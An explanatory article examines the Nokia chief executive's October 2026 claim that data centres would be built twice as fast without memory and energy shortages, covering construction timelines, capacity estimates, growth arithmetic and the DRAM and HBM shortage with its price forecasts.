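# Nokia's chief executive on supply limits and the pace of data centre building

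## What did Nokia's chief executive say about data centres?

Justin Hotard, the chief executive of the Finnish network equipment company Nokia, said in October 2026 that the companies building data centres would probably build them twice as fast if they could. He named shortages of memory chips and energy. Data centres house servers and the power, cooling and network links they need, and the current boom is mostly in servers that train and run AI models. Hotard made the remarks on The Tech Download, a podcast from the business broadcaster CNBC. Dina (2026) reported them in *Nokia CEO says data centres would go up twice as fast*, published by the technology site The Next Web on 5 October.

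He made three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The claim about pace made the headlines. Hotard said that if "our customers could build 2x faster, they probably would". This is Hotard's opinion of what other companies would be willing to do in circumstances they are not in, not a measurement. It comes with no starting rate, period or count of projects waiting for parts, so nobody could check the factor of two against a record. The figure is probably best read as a round number meaning "a lot faster". A supplier who talks to buyers all the time may well be right that they want to build faster.

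Hotard also said that the present pace of building does not count as overbuilding, which means building more capacity than future revenue can pay for. He bases this on his claim about pace, most clearly in the longer version of the passage in ServerNews' *Если бы не дефицит компонентов, ЦОД строились бы вдвое быстрее, считает Nokia* (2026), a Russian report of the same podcast. There he argues that nobody can accuse the industry of building too much, because customers could be building twice as fast, and adds that this makes him confident the expansion is at an early stage. His argument also has to assume that customers will earn their money back, since their willingness to build shows only that they expect to. Dina notes doubts about this from the consultancy Bain and in a recent Brookings paper.

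Hotard also said that even if no new frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, came out for three years, there would be a great deal of progress to make by putting the existing technology to use. Both reports take this to mean that demand for data centres would hold up. Progress is slightly different from demand, though, since people could find many new uses for AI on machines already bought. A three-year gap would also remove one source of demand, because training new models is among the main uses of data centres. For demand to hold up, the work of running existing models would have to grow enough to make up for that loss.

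The Next Web's headline leaves out the customers and the word "probably", turning Hotard's remark into a forecast that data centres would go up twice as fast with enough supply. The forecast is right only if customers are willing to build that fast and nothing besides memory and energy, such as electricians, transformers or loans, runs short before the pace has doubled. Hotard's own words do not commit him to this forecast.

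The Russian version changes the meaning further. Translated back into English, it describes customers who could build twice as fast and surely could, dropping the "if" and changing "would" to "could". Read literally, that means builders have spare capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage, so the English wording is the better guide. ServerNews also blames a shortage of components in general and does not mention memory. Its opening sentence treats energy and finance as separate, familiar limits. The distinction between components and energy matters because a new chip factory does nothing to relieve an electricity shortage.

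"Twice as fast" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each site takes half as long to build, or that the industry adds twice as much capacity in a year. Builders could double the capacity they add each year by starting twice as many sites, even if no site were finished sooner.

### Hotard and Nokia

Hotard became Nokia's chief executive on 1 April 2025. He came from the chipmaker Intel, where he had run the Data Center & AI Group since 2024. In *Inside information* (2025), Nokia's announcement of the appointment, the board's chair, Sari Baldauf, praised his knowledge of AI and data centre markets and called those markets critical to Nokia's growth. Before Intel, he spent nine years at the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he last led the supercomputing and AI business, according to Nokia's biography of him, *Justin Hotard*. He started out at Motorola in 1996 as an engineer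 deploying mobile networks for American phone companies.

So he knows the trade well from the seller's side. Someone in that position hears early about orders that suppliers cannot fill, but much less about whether the buyers' own customers will pay.

Nokia, which many people still associate with mobile phones, sells networking equipment, not AI chips or memory. Its *Solutions* page for AI and cloud companies lists switches, which pass data between the servers in a building, and routers, which direct traffic between networks. It also lists optical equipment, which sends data as light through glass fibre within a data centre or from one to another.

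Every new data centre is therefore a possible sale for Nokia, and Hotard has an interest in people believing that the boom will last. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has the same interest. It invested a billion dollars in Nokia in October 2025, as Blackman (2026) recalls in *Bullish Nvidia proclaims AI-RAN work with Nokia as EMEA telcos pile in*. Scarce electricity also has an upside for Nokia. In September 2026 a Nokia executive told Tomás (2026), in *Nokia says AI pushes optical networks into the scale-across era*, that limited power was affecting where data centres go, and that this created demand for new fibre and optical links.

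Hotard may still be right, and his optimism is at least consistent. In October 2025 he told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Express Tribune, that AI was at the start of a long upswing comparable to the internet in the 1990s. He allowed then for a bubble and a trough along the way, and said Nokia would look past them to the longer trend. His remark about overbuilding a year later was firmer. On 22 October 2026 he repeated that the demand was no short-lived spike and said, as Ojanperä reported in *Nokian Hotard*, that it now exceeded what Nokia could supply.

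### From empty land to running servers

Knowing the order of work on a building site, and whose money is at risk at each stage, helps show where a shortage of memory or electricity causes problems.

A data centre project begins with land, and developers choose it mostly for its access to electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, explains in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that distance from users matters little because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the answer takes to cross the globe. American developers have favoured states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation.

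The developer then applies to the local authorities for permission to build. This typically requires air quality, water and building permits, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A site normally needs the air permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The developer may be a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, or a specialist like Vantage or QTS, which builds campuses and leases out the space. The developer pays for this early work and loses the money if the permits never come. Detailed design and fundraising take about another six months, according to Bizety's *AI Factory* (2025), a trade blog's guide to the process. A specialist combines its own equity with loans and sometimes government grants, while a hyperscaler can fund much of the project from its own profits. This is all capital spending, which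 is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers.

Supplying a large data centre with power requires a separate construction project. Large data centres are usually measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the average power draw of the city of Seattle. Developers cannot feasibly get that much continuous power from existing grid capacity, so they build near power plants, according to *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center powering the future* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026). A developer who wants a grid supply joins the grid connection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission and equipment to draw power from the network or feed it in. Some developers start with other power sources instead of waiting. The plan for Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's large site in Texas, was to start on gas turbines beside the buildings and connect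 to the grid later. According to Epoch AI, even a site with its own power plant almost always connects to the grid at some point, so it also needs a substation.

People in the United States disagree about who should pay for the grid work. A new line or transformer built for one data centre becomes part of a network whose costs everybody shares, so households may end up paying some of the bill. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, the Department of Energy proposed that users requesting a connection for sites of 20 megawatts or more pay 100 per cent of the network upgrades. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, addressed the matter in orders to the regional grid operators. Construction Dive reports that FERC told them to have cost recovery agreements, so that large customers pay their share and carry the risk.

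One buyer, Microsoft, says that its data centre in Wisconsin will not raise local energy bills because it paid in advance for its energy and electrical infrastructure, Global Construction Review reports. According to Utility Dive, Microsoft said it was fully committed to covering the infrastructure costs of its data centres, but it objected to a transmission company's proposed charges, arguing that they could make large customers pay twice.

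The next step is to construct the building and install its power and cooling equipment. Bizety allows 16 to 30 months for the shell, switchgear, batteries, generators and chillers together. Microsoft's *Hansen Farm datacenter construction update* gives 18 to 24 months for a site in Manassas, Virginia, which is within that range. AI makes the job harder. Racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, are now so heavy that builders set them on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors used in older data centres. An AI rack can use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary one, and air cannot remove that much heat. Instead, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and transfers the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside release it.

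The servers and network equipment, including Nokia's, go in only after that, and this stage is comparatively quick. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, and Bizety gives three to six months for installation and testing. Bizety's figures for design, construction and fitting out add up to 25 to 42 months if each stage starts after the previous one ends. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but large sites open in stages, so the whole campus may not be finished by then.

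Epoch AI estimates that a data centre has a capital cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt its servers can draw. Land, buildings and utility works take most of the construction time but account for only about $12 billion of that cost. The other $26 billion pays for servers and network equipment, which arrive in the last few months. If a specialist company put up the building, the tenant normally buys this equipment. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from the hyperscalers, and pay the rent with money from users and investors. The customers Hotard refers to are presumably mostly the hyperscalers, whose willingness to build depends on AI developers being able to pay that rent.

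### What accelerators and memory do

Most of the $26 billion goes on accelerators, which are chips built to run AI calculations, and on the equipment around them. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, which cost between $25,000 and $40,000 each, according to Goldman and Rapp. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. To run the model, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers over and over, and an accelerator is fast because it does a huge number of these calculations at once.

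The numbers have to be stored close by in memory while this goes on. The basic kind of memory is DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of it. Accelerators use a form called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. The manufacturer stacks DRAM chips and places the stack right beside the accelerator to feed it data quickly.

Both the amount of memory and its speed matter. One type of Nvidia rack that Microsoft uses holds 72 GPUs and 14 terabytes of pooled memory, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. That is a little over 190 gigabytes per GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so its operator has to spread it over at least six GPUs. Speed matters because the GPUs must fetch a good part of those parameters again for each new piece of text they produce. If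 the memory delivers them slowly, the expensive GPUs sit idle much of the time.

An accelerator designed around HBM doesn't work without it, so a shortage of memory is in practice a shortage of finished accelerators. It delays a project near the end, when the developer may already have a powered and cooled building but no accelerators to put in it. A shortage of electricity can stop the same project before anyone has cleared the land. The scarcest input at a given moment, called the binding limit, sets the pace, so more memory doesn't help a developer who is still waiting for a substation. The binding limit can differ from site to site.

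## How fast are data centres being built, and what would twice as fast mean?

Hotard did not specify the rate of building that his customers would double. Analysts measure the pace by company spending, the gigawatts of capacity that open each year, and the estimated computing power of the chips being installed. These three measures are growing at quite different speeds.

Spending is the easiest measure to follow because listed companies publish it. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta came to about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives their plans for 2026 as of October: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion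 for Meta. These plans total as much as $740 billion, which is 80 per cent more than in 2025 and slightly more than the Tom's Hardware headline figure.

These budgets are a fair guide to the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 per cent of American GDP, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI.

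Gigawatts are harder to count, and trackers disagree on the totals. Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects, follows 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts, all announced since 2024. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly six gigawatts opened in 2025, a record. Developers scheduled at least 16 gigawatts more for 2026, but Sightline expects 30 to 50 per cent of that not to open by the end of the year. That would leave roughly 8 to 11 gigawatts, 1.3 to 1.9 times the 2025 figure.

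Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to study individual AI sites. The 99 sites on its list have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to servers and network equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI thinks the list covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. If the missing sites get as much computing out of each watt, the world has about 34 gigawatts of IT power for AI. These figures are totals, and subtracting an older total would not give the yearly rate of building, because Epoch AI keeps adding sites to its list, which had 86 in September.

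The record for IT power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the current record at 1,246 megawatts. Plans for the next two years look slower. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the record will take around 20 months to double. But a larger site may well open first, because Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started.

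Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold and expresses their combined computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do the same number of calculations. Juniewicz and You (2026) calculate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, it grew roughly sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

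### Why spending, gigawatts and computing power grow at different rates

Companies start paying for a data centre before it opens, so a company that speeds up its building spends more well before it opens more capacity. Take a company that opens one gigawatt this year and one next year, and plans to open two the year after. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt at $12 billion for construction and $26 billion for servers and network equipment. Suppose the company pays for construction a year ahead and for the equipment in the year of opening. This year it spends $26 billion on equipment and $12 billion on construction, or $38 billion. Next year it spends $26 billion on equipment and $24 billion on construction, or $50 billion. Its spending rises by almost a third, although it opens one gigawatt in both years.

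Higher prices have a similar effect, because more expensive memory raises the cost of a server without making the data centre any bigger. Over the longer run this may not have mattered much, as the cost of AI chips per watt they draw has stayed almost flat, according to Epoch AI. A sharp rise in memory prices would change that.

Some of the money goes to things other than new AI sites, such as replacing servers in existing buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses. At Epoch AI's average cost, the $410 billion that four companies spent in 2025 would have paid for almost 11 gigawatts of IT power, but Sightline counted fewer than six for the whole industry. Early payments and other uses of the money probably account for much of the gap, though Sightline may also have missed some construction.

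Computing power grows faster than either spending or gigawatts because each generation of chips does more calculations with the same electricity and the same money. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while its computing power grew around fourfold a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, called TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. But Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that the computing power of those shipments doubled, because more of the chips were a newer, more powerful type.

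A data centre with better chips can have more computing power than one that uses more electricity. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power, a fifth less than the 1,037 megawatts at the campus Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Yet Abilene has a quarter more computing power, according to Epoch AI. An operator that cannot get more electricity can therefore add computing power by installing better chips.

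Hotard was talking about building, so gigawatts opened per year probably come closest to what he meant. The data on computing power are better, though, and computing power matters more to anyone who wants to know how much AI the new sites can run.

### How much of the capacity planned for 2026 opened on time

With a few weeks of the year left, nobody has a final figure for 2026. In February, Sightline forecast that 30 to 50 per cent would be late. It compared the opening dates that developers had announced with evidence of construction, permits and grid connections. The main reasons it gave for the delays included power shortages, scarce equipment and local opposition.

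Of the 110 data centre projects due in 2025, 26 per cent ran late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), so about three-quarters opened on schedule. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that the energy data firm Currence found another 10 per cent of projects had quietly moved their opening dates. If those count as late too, the share on schedule falls to a little under two-thirds.

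Currence's July forecast for 2026 has the same 777 sites, 16 gigawatts and range of 30 to 50 per cent as Sightline's February estimate. It is therefore best treated as the February estimate published again rather than as confirmation.

In February, Sightline found only 5 of the 16 gigawatts under construction and no sign of work on the other 11. A large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that had not started by then would normally not be finished by December. On those numbers, more than two-thirds of the capacity would be late, and 2026 would fall short of the 2025 record. Yet Sightline expected at least half to open on time, and one of its analysts told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025. Both expectations can be right only if developers built much faster than usual or Sightline had missed sites where work was already under way.

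SemiAnalysis, a research firm with its own model of the industry, argues that Sightline missed a great deal of construction. It searched for building work using software trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, and says that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than five gigawatts under construction. The investment bank Jefferies reached an estimate closer to Sightline's. In June it found that builders had started only half of the American capacity due in 2026, according to ServerNews' Russian report *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). ServerNews adds that developers may announce much more capacity than they build.

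SemiAnalysis is probably right at least in part, since Sightline's forecast requires more construction than Sightline counted. The share delayed in 2026 could therefore be lower than 30 to 50 per cent. It is unlikely to be close to zero, given the delays in 2025 and how easily even the largest projects are delayed. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025, which Epoch AI took as a sign that it would finish later than planned.

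### Finishing each site in half the time

The data centre projects that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). If "twice as fast" means that builders finish each site in half the time, the range would be from just over six months to about 1.8 years.

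A plentiful supply of memory would not double the pace of data centre building. Installing and testing the servers takes only three to six months of the two years or more in Bizety's schedule, so eliminating that stage would shorten the project by a quarter at most. A developer with a finished building but no accelerators would gain more, because the wait for chips comes on top of the normal schedule. But clearing the land, putting up the building and installing the cooling would take as long as before.

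Faster building also raises the capacity that opens each year only temporarily, unless developers start more sites as well. Suppose they start 10 gigawatts of sites every year and each site takes two years to build. Then 20 gigawatts are under construction at any time, and 10 gigawatts open each year. If all the work suddenly goes twice as fast, the 20 gigawatts already under construction open within the next 12 months. After that, the rate returns to 10 gigawatts a year, because developers are still starting only 10 gigawatts a year. The faster pace is still worth having, because new sites open after one year instead of two.

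### Opening twice as much capacity each year

The other meaning of "twice as fast" is twice as much new capacity each year. This fits Hotard's argument better, since he was talking about how much customers would build. At twice the 2025 rate, nearly 12 gigawatts would open in a year, up from nearly six. The schedules for 2026 already totalled 16 gigawatts.

A doubling is harder to reach when measured against 2026. If Sightline is right that 8 to 11 gigawatts will open, opening all 16 on time would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Removing every delay would double the pace only if half of the year's capacity is late, the worst case in Sightline's range. If SemiAnalysis is right that fewer projects are late, the gain would be smaller. This is only a rough check on Hotard's figure, because some announced projects may never find a tenant, and developers might have announced more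 than 16 gigawatts if supplies had been plentiful.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the installed stock, meaning all the AI computing power in place, grew at the same rate and nobody retired old chips, it would be 2^(*t*/0.75) times its current size after *t* years, or about 2.5 times after one year.

Now suppose that sales double today and then keep growing at the old rate. Additions from today on are twice what they would have been, but the existing stock is unchanged, so the total stock after *t* years, as a multiple of today's, is 2 × 2^(*t*/0.75) − 1. After one year that is about 4.0. The old path would have taken another six months to reach that level.

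| Time since sales doubled | Stock on the old path | Stock with doubled sales | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 months |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.1 months |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 11.7 | 7.9 months |
| 3 years | 16.0 | 31.0 | 8.6 months |

Doubling sales today brings them to the level they would otherwise have reached in nine months, and they stay nine months ahead of the old path from then on. The stock of chips takes longer to catch up because it still includes those sold before the change, so its lead approaches nine months but never reaches it. For someone waiting for more computing power, a permanent doubling of sales therefore makes much less difference than "twice as fast" suggests. After the first year, the computing power arrives about half a year earlier than it would have, and the gain never exceeds nine months.

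A doubling gives a longer lead when sales are growing more slowly, because the old path takes longer to catch up. If sales doubled only once a year, the lead would approach 12 months.

Doubling the speed of growth would also add more to the stock than doubling sales once. If sales and the stock doubled every four and a half months instead of every nine, the stock after a year would be 6.3 times today's, compared with 4.0 times if sales doubled once. Nothing in Hotard's remark suggests that he meant doubling the speed of growth.

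The assumptions hold up reasonably well. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, close to the 2.5 in the example. Old chips go out of service, but most of the stock is less than two years old, so Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference (*AI Chip Sales*). The sales estimates are less certain and could typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

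More importantly, the sales data cover chips delivered to buyers, whether or not they are running yet. Epoch AI normally allows one quarter between a chip's sale and its use. If sales doubled but the supply of powered buildings did not, many of the extra chips would wait much longer than that, and the lead in the table would consist mostly of chips in storage. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, so every extra gigawatt of chips needs about two gigawatts of electricity supply.

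## Why is memory short, and how does that slow data centres?

Memory is short because AI servers need far more of it than memory makers had planned for, and new factories take years to build. Large cloud companies have mostly coped by paying more, while makers of phones and PCs have had to accept less. The shortage has therefore probably raised the cost of data centres more than it has delayed them.

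### Why AI servers need so much memory

A trillion parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes, and every user's conversation needs more memory on top of that. While the model produces an answer, the server stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new word. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text, and every conversation needs its own. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes for each short piece of text, a document of 100,000 pieces needs 10 gigabytes, and a hundred users with documents that long need 1,000 gigabytes, as much as the parameters.

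Accelerators use HBM because they have to fetch all this very quickly. Manufacturers etch its memory cells into silicon wafers much as they do for ordinary DRAM. They then make thousands of tiny holes through each chip, fill the holes with copper, grind the chips thin and bond eight or more chips on top of a base chip. The copper carries data through the stack over more than a thousand lines at once, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

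Each bit of HBM uses more of the wafer than a bit of ordinary DRAM because the holes and extra wiring take up space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, since one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve chips bonds successfully 98 per cent of the time, only 78 per cent of the stacks work (0.98 to the twelfth power).

Every wafer moved to HBM therefore reduces the total amount of memory produced. Suppose a bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM, and a factory moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM. The other four-fifths still yield 80 per cent of the old output, but the HBM wafers add less than 7 per cent, so the factory makes about 13 per cent fewer bits from the same number of wafers. TrendForce (2026), a research firm that tracks memory prices, expects the reduced supply of ordinary DRAM to help keep prices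 rising through 2027.

AI agents also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by running programs, opening files and searching the web. The model runs on accelerators, but those programs run on general-purpose processors, or CPUs, which have their own memory. Data centres used to have about four GPUs for every CPU. They now have about two and may be heading for one, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each CPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. At two GPUs per CPU, that is 750 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per GPU, about four times the HBM per GPU in the Microsoft racks described earlier.

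### How far prices have risen

Buyers spent just under $200 billion on DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, 369 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint. TrendForce put the total at $192.6 billion, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). That is 365 per cent more than the $41.4 billion TrendForce gave for the same quarter of 2025 in *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

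Very little of the latest increase in revenue came from selling more memory. Counterpoint found that shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4 per cent. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) makes clear that this figure compares the third quarter with the second, though some reports put it beside the yearly rise in revenue, where it is easy to mistake for a yearly figure. TrendForce reports that revenue grew by 24.5 per cent between those two quarters, so the average price of a bit rose by about 20 per cent in three months (1.245 ÷ 1.04).

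The price rise over the whole year is harder to work out because it depends on how much shipments grew in that time. If they grew by 15 to 25 per cent, the average price rose to about 3.8 to 4.1 times its level a year earlier. Mistaking the 4 per cent for a yearly figure would give 4.5 times.

DRAM cost an average of $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte, in the third quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* also quotes a Counterpoint director who says that DRAM once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. That must refer to a time before the third quarter of 2025. At 30 cents, the $41.4 billion spent in that quarter would have bought about 138 billion gigabits, a third more than buyers got a year later, and nothing suggests that shipments have fallen.

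Some products' prices have risen more than the average. The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and many servers, went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, about five and a half times as much. Herbst (2026) reported these figures in the Fortune article *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, citing an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules.

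Prices are now rising more slowly. In February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce expects a rise of 10 to 15 per cent, or 15 to 20 per cent with HBM included. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM in 2027: 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 per cent in the second, and 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two. If the forecasts from the fourth quarter of 2026 on all held, conventional DRAM would cost 19 to 51 per cent more at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. The forecasts have not been very stable, though, as less than two weeks earlier TrendForce had expected price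 rises to speed up at the start of 2027.

Evertiq, citing TrendForce, gives two reasons why memory prices are rising more slowly. Price ceilings in long-term contracts cover nearly half of the volume buyers purchase, and PC and phone makers can hardly absorb further increases. Neither of these increases supply, so the slowdown does not mean that memory is becoming plentiful.

HBM may become more expensive just as ordinary DRAM prices level off. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, the leading type at the time, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025). A year later, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found the two close to the same price. At the same price per bit, a manufacturer earns more from a wafer of ordinary DRAM than from a wafer of HBM, because the DRAM wafer yields more bits. Manufacturers would therefore want a higher price for HBM before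 allocating more wafers to it. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise by 70 to 140 per cent in 2027. That would raise the cost of accelerators in particular.

### Why supply responds so slowly

To make much more DRAM, a manufacturer has to build another factory, fit out a cleanroom, install the machines and get the process working reliably. Even then, each wafer takes months to process. According to *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), from TrendForce's memory price service DRAMeXchange, several makers plan to open new capacity in 2027, but production will not increase much until the second half of that year, and large amounts of memory will not come out until 2028.

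Until then, the makers are getting what they can from existing factories by moving to newer processes that fit more bits on a wafer and by switching production lines between products less often. According to I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026*, only Samsung and SK hynix had room to expand their lines, and then only slightly, while Micron was waiting for a new American factory that would not open before 2027. More spending in 2026 would therefore add hardly any memory that year.

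The makers also had good reason to be careful. Most of the cost of a memory factory comes before it sells anything, and the owner then keeps it running as long as the price covers materials and power. When several new factories open together, no owner wants to be the one to cut output, and prices can fall a long way. Counterpoint estimates that server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in the last big boom, in 2018. When the present boom began, DRAM cost only a fraction of that. The two prices cover slightly different products, but the fall was clearly large.

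Before 2026, TrendForce expected Samsung to invest $20 billion in DRAM that year, 11 per cent more than in 2025, and SK hynix to invest $20.5 billion, 17 per cent more. Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter was $72.8 billion, so its planned budget for the whole year was less than a month's sales. The companies may have raised their budgets since then, but factories they decided to build after seeing the prices of early 2026 will mostly open too late to help in 2027.

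Long-term contracts make it less risky for a manufacturer to build, because it knows it can sell part of the output. SK hynix has such contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Counting the deals it is still negotiating, it described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out until 2029, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, a Korean news report. But these contracts leave less memory for other buyers to compete for, and a small change in supply or demand then moves the price of that remaining memory a lot.

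Even some contracts no longer guarantee delivery. Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, said the company could not get enough memory under its contracts and had to buy on the spot market, where prices were 30 to 50 per cent higher. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. This seems to conflict with TrendForce's forecast that shipments will grow in the fourth quarter. The sources may have meant the memory left for smaller customers such as Team Group, which could shrink even as total output rises.

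### When supply might catch up

Forecasts differ by about two years, and most of those with later dates come from companies that sell memory. The predictions below appeared in October, November and early December 2026. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reported TrendForce's prediction, 凤凰网 reported Counterpoint's, Herbst reported Team Group's and SK hynix's, and 권 reported Samsung's. The last row comes from TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*.

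| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 27 November | Conventional DRAM prices first fall in early 2028, or in late 2027 if server purchases slow sharply | Sells market research, with no obvious stake in the answer |
| Counterpoint | Early November | Prices stay high through 2027, and most new factories start up in 2028 | Sells market research |
| Team Group | 2 November | Supply and demand balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Sells memory modules and has just made record quarterly revenue |
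| Samsung | October | Shortage lasts through 2028 | Largest maker of DRAM |
| SK hynix | October | Shortage lasts until 2030 | Second-largest maker, negotiating long-term contracts |
| GF Securities | Reported 1 December | DRAM prices halve in 2028 | Broker that favours memory makers' shares |

A memory maker gains if its customers expect a long shortage, since they will then sign longer contracts at higher prices, so SK hynix's date of 2030 deserves the most caution. The forecast still has some value, because SK hynix knows its own order book best. EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) reports that GF Securities favours shares in Micron, SK hynix and Samsung. GF Securities' forecast of falling prices is a little more credible because it does nothing to promote those shares.

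TrendForce and Samsung could both be right about 2028, because prices can begin to fall while memory is still scarcer than it was in 2024. The factory dates are probably the most reliable part of the forecasts, because a plant that is not yet under construction cannot produce much in 2027. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who does not sell memory, also expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Substantial relief before 2028 would therefore have to come mainly from weaker demand.

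### Late servers or dearer servers

A memory shortage could slow a data centre directly by delaying the servers for a finished building. There is little public evidence that this happens often. In February, TrendForce found that cloud companies, server makers and PC makers generally could not get all the DRAM they wanted. But a cloud company that gets less memory than it ordered may use up its stocks, put less in each server or buy elsewhere at a higher price. Reports that a named cloud company or server maker delivered late because of memory would be stronger evidence, but they are hard to find.

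Server shipments suggest that the shortage has not caused widespread delays. In October 2025, TrendForce expected global shipments to grow by about 4 per cent in 2026. By July 2026, despite the worst memory shortage in years, it had raised its forecast to 17 per cent and expected faster growth in 2027. These figures cover all kinds of servers, and shipments might have grown even faster if memory had been plentiful. Demand was much stronger than TrendForce had expected, which is partly why memory ran short.

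In the autumn, some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM, and North American cloud companies quickly took what they had given up, according to TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*, which reprints a TrendForce statement. That supports Hotard, since it means his largest potential customers wanted more memory even at very high prices. The Chinese companies also cut their orders for solid-state drives, which use another kind of memory chip called NAND flash. They did so partly because they could not get enough GPUs, so memory was apparently not what held them back. Extra North American orders did not make up for the cuts in solid-state drives, so flash storage looks like much less of an obstacle than DRAM.

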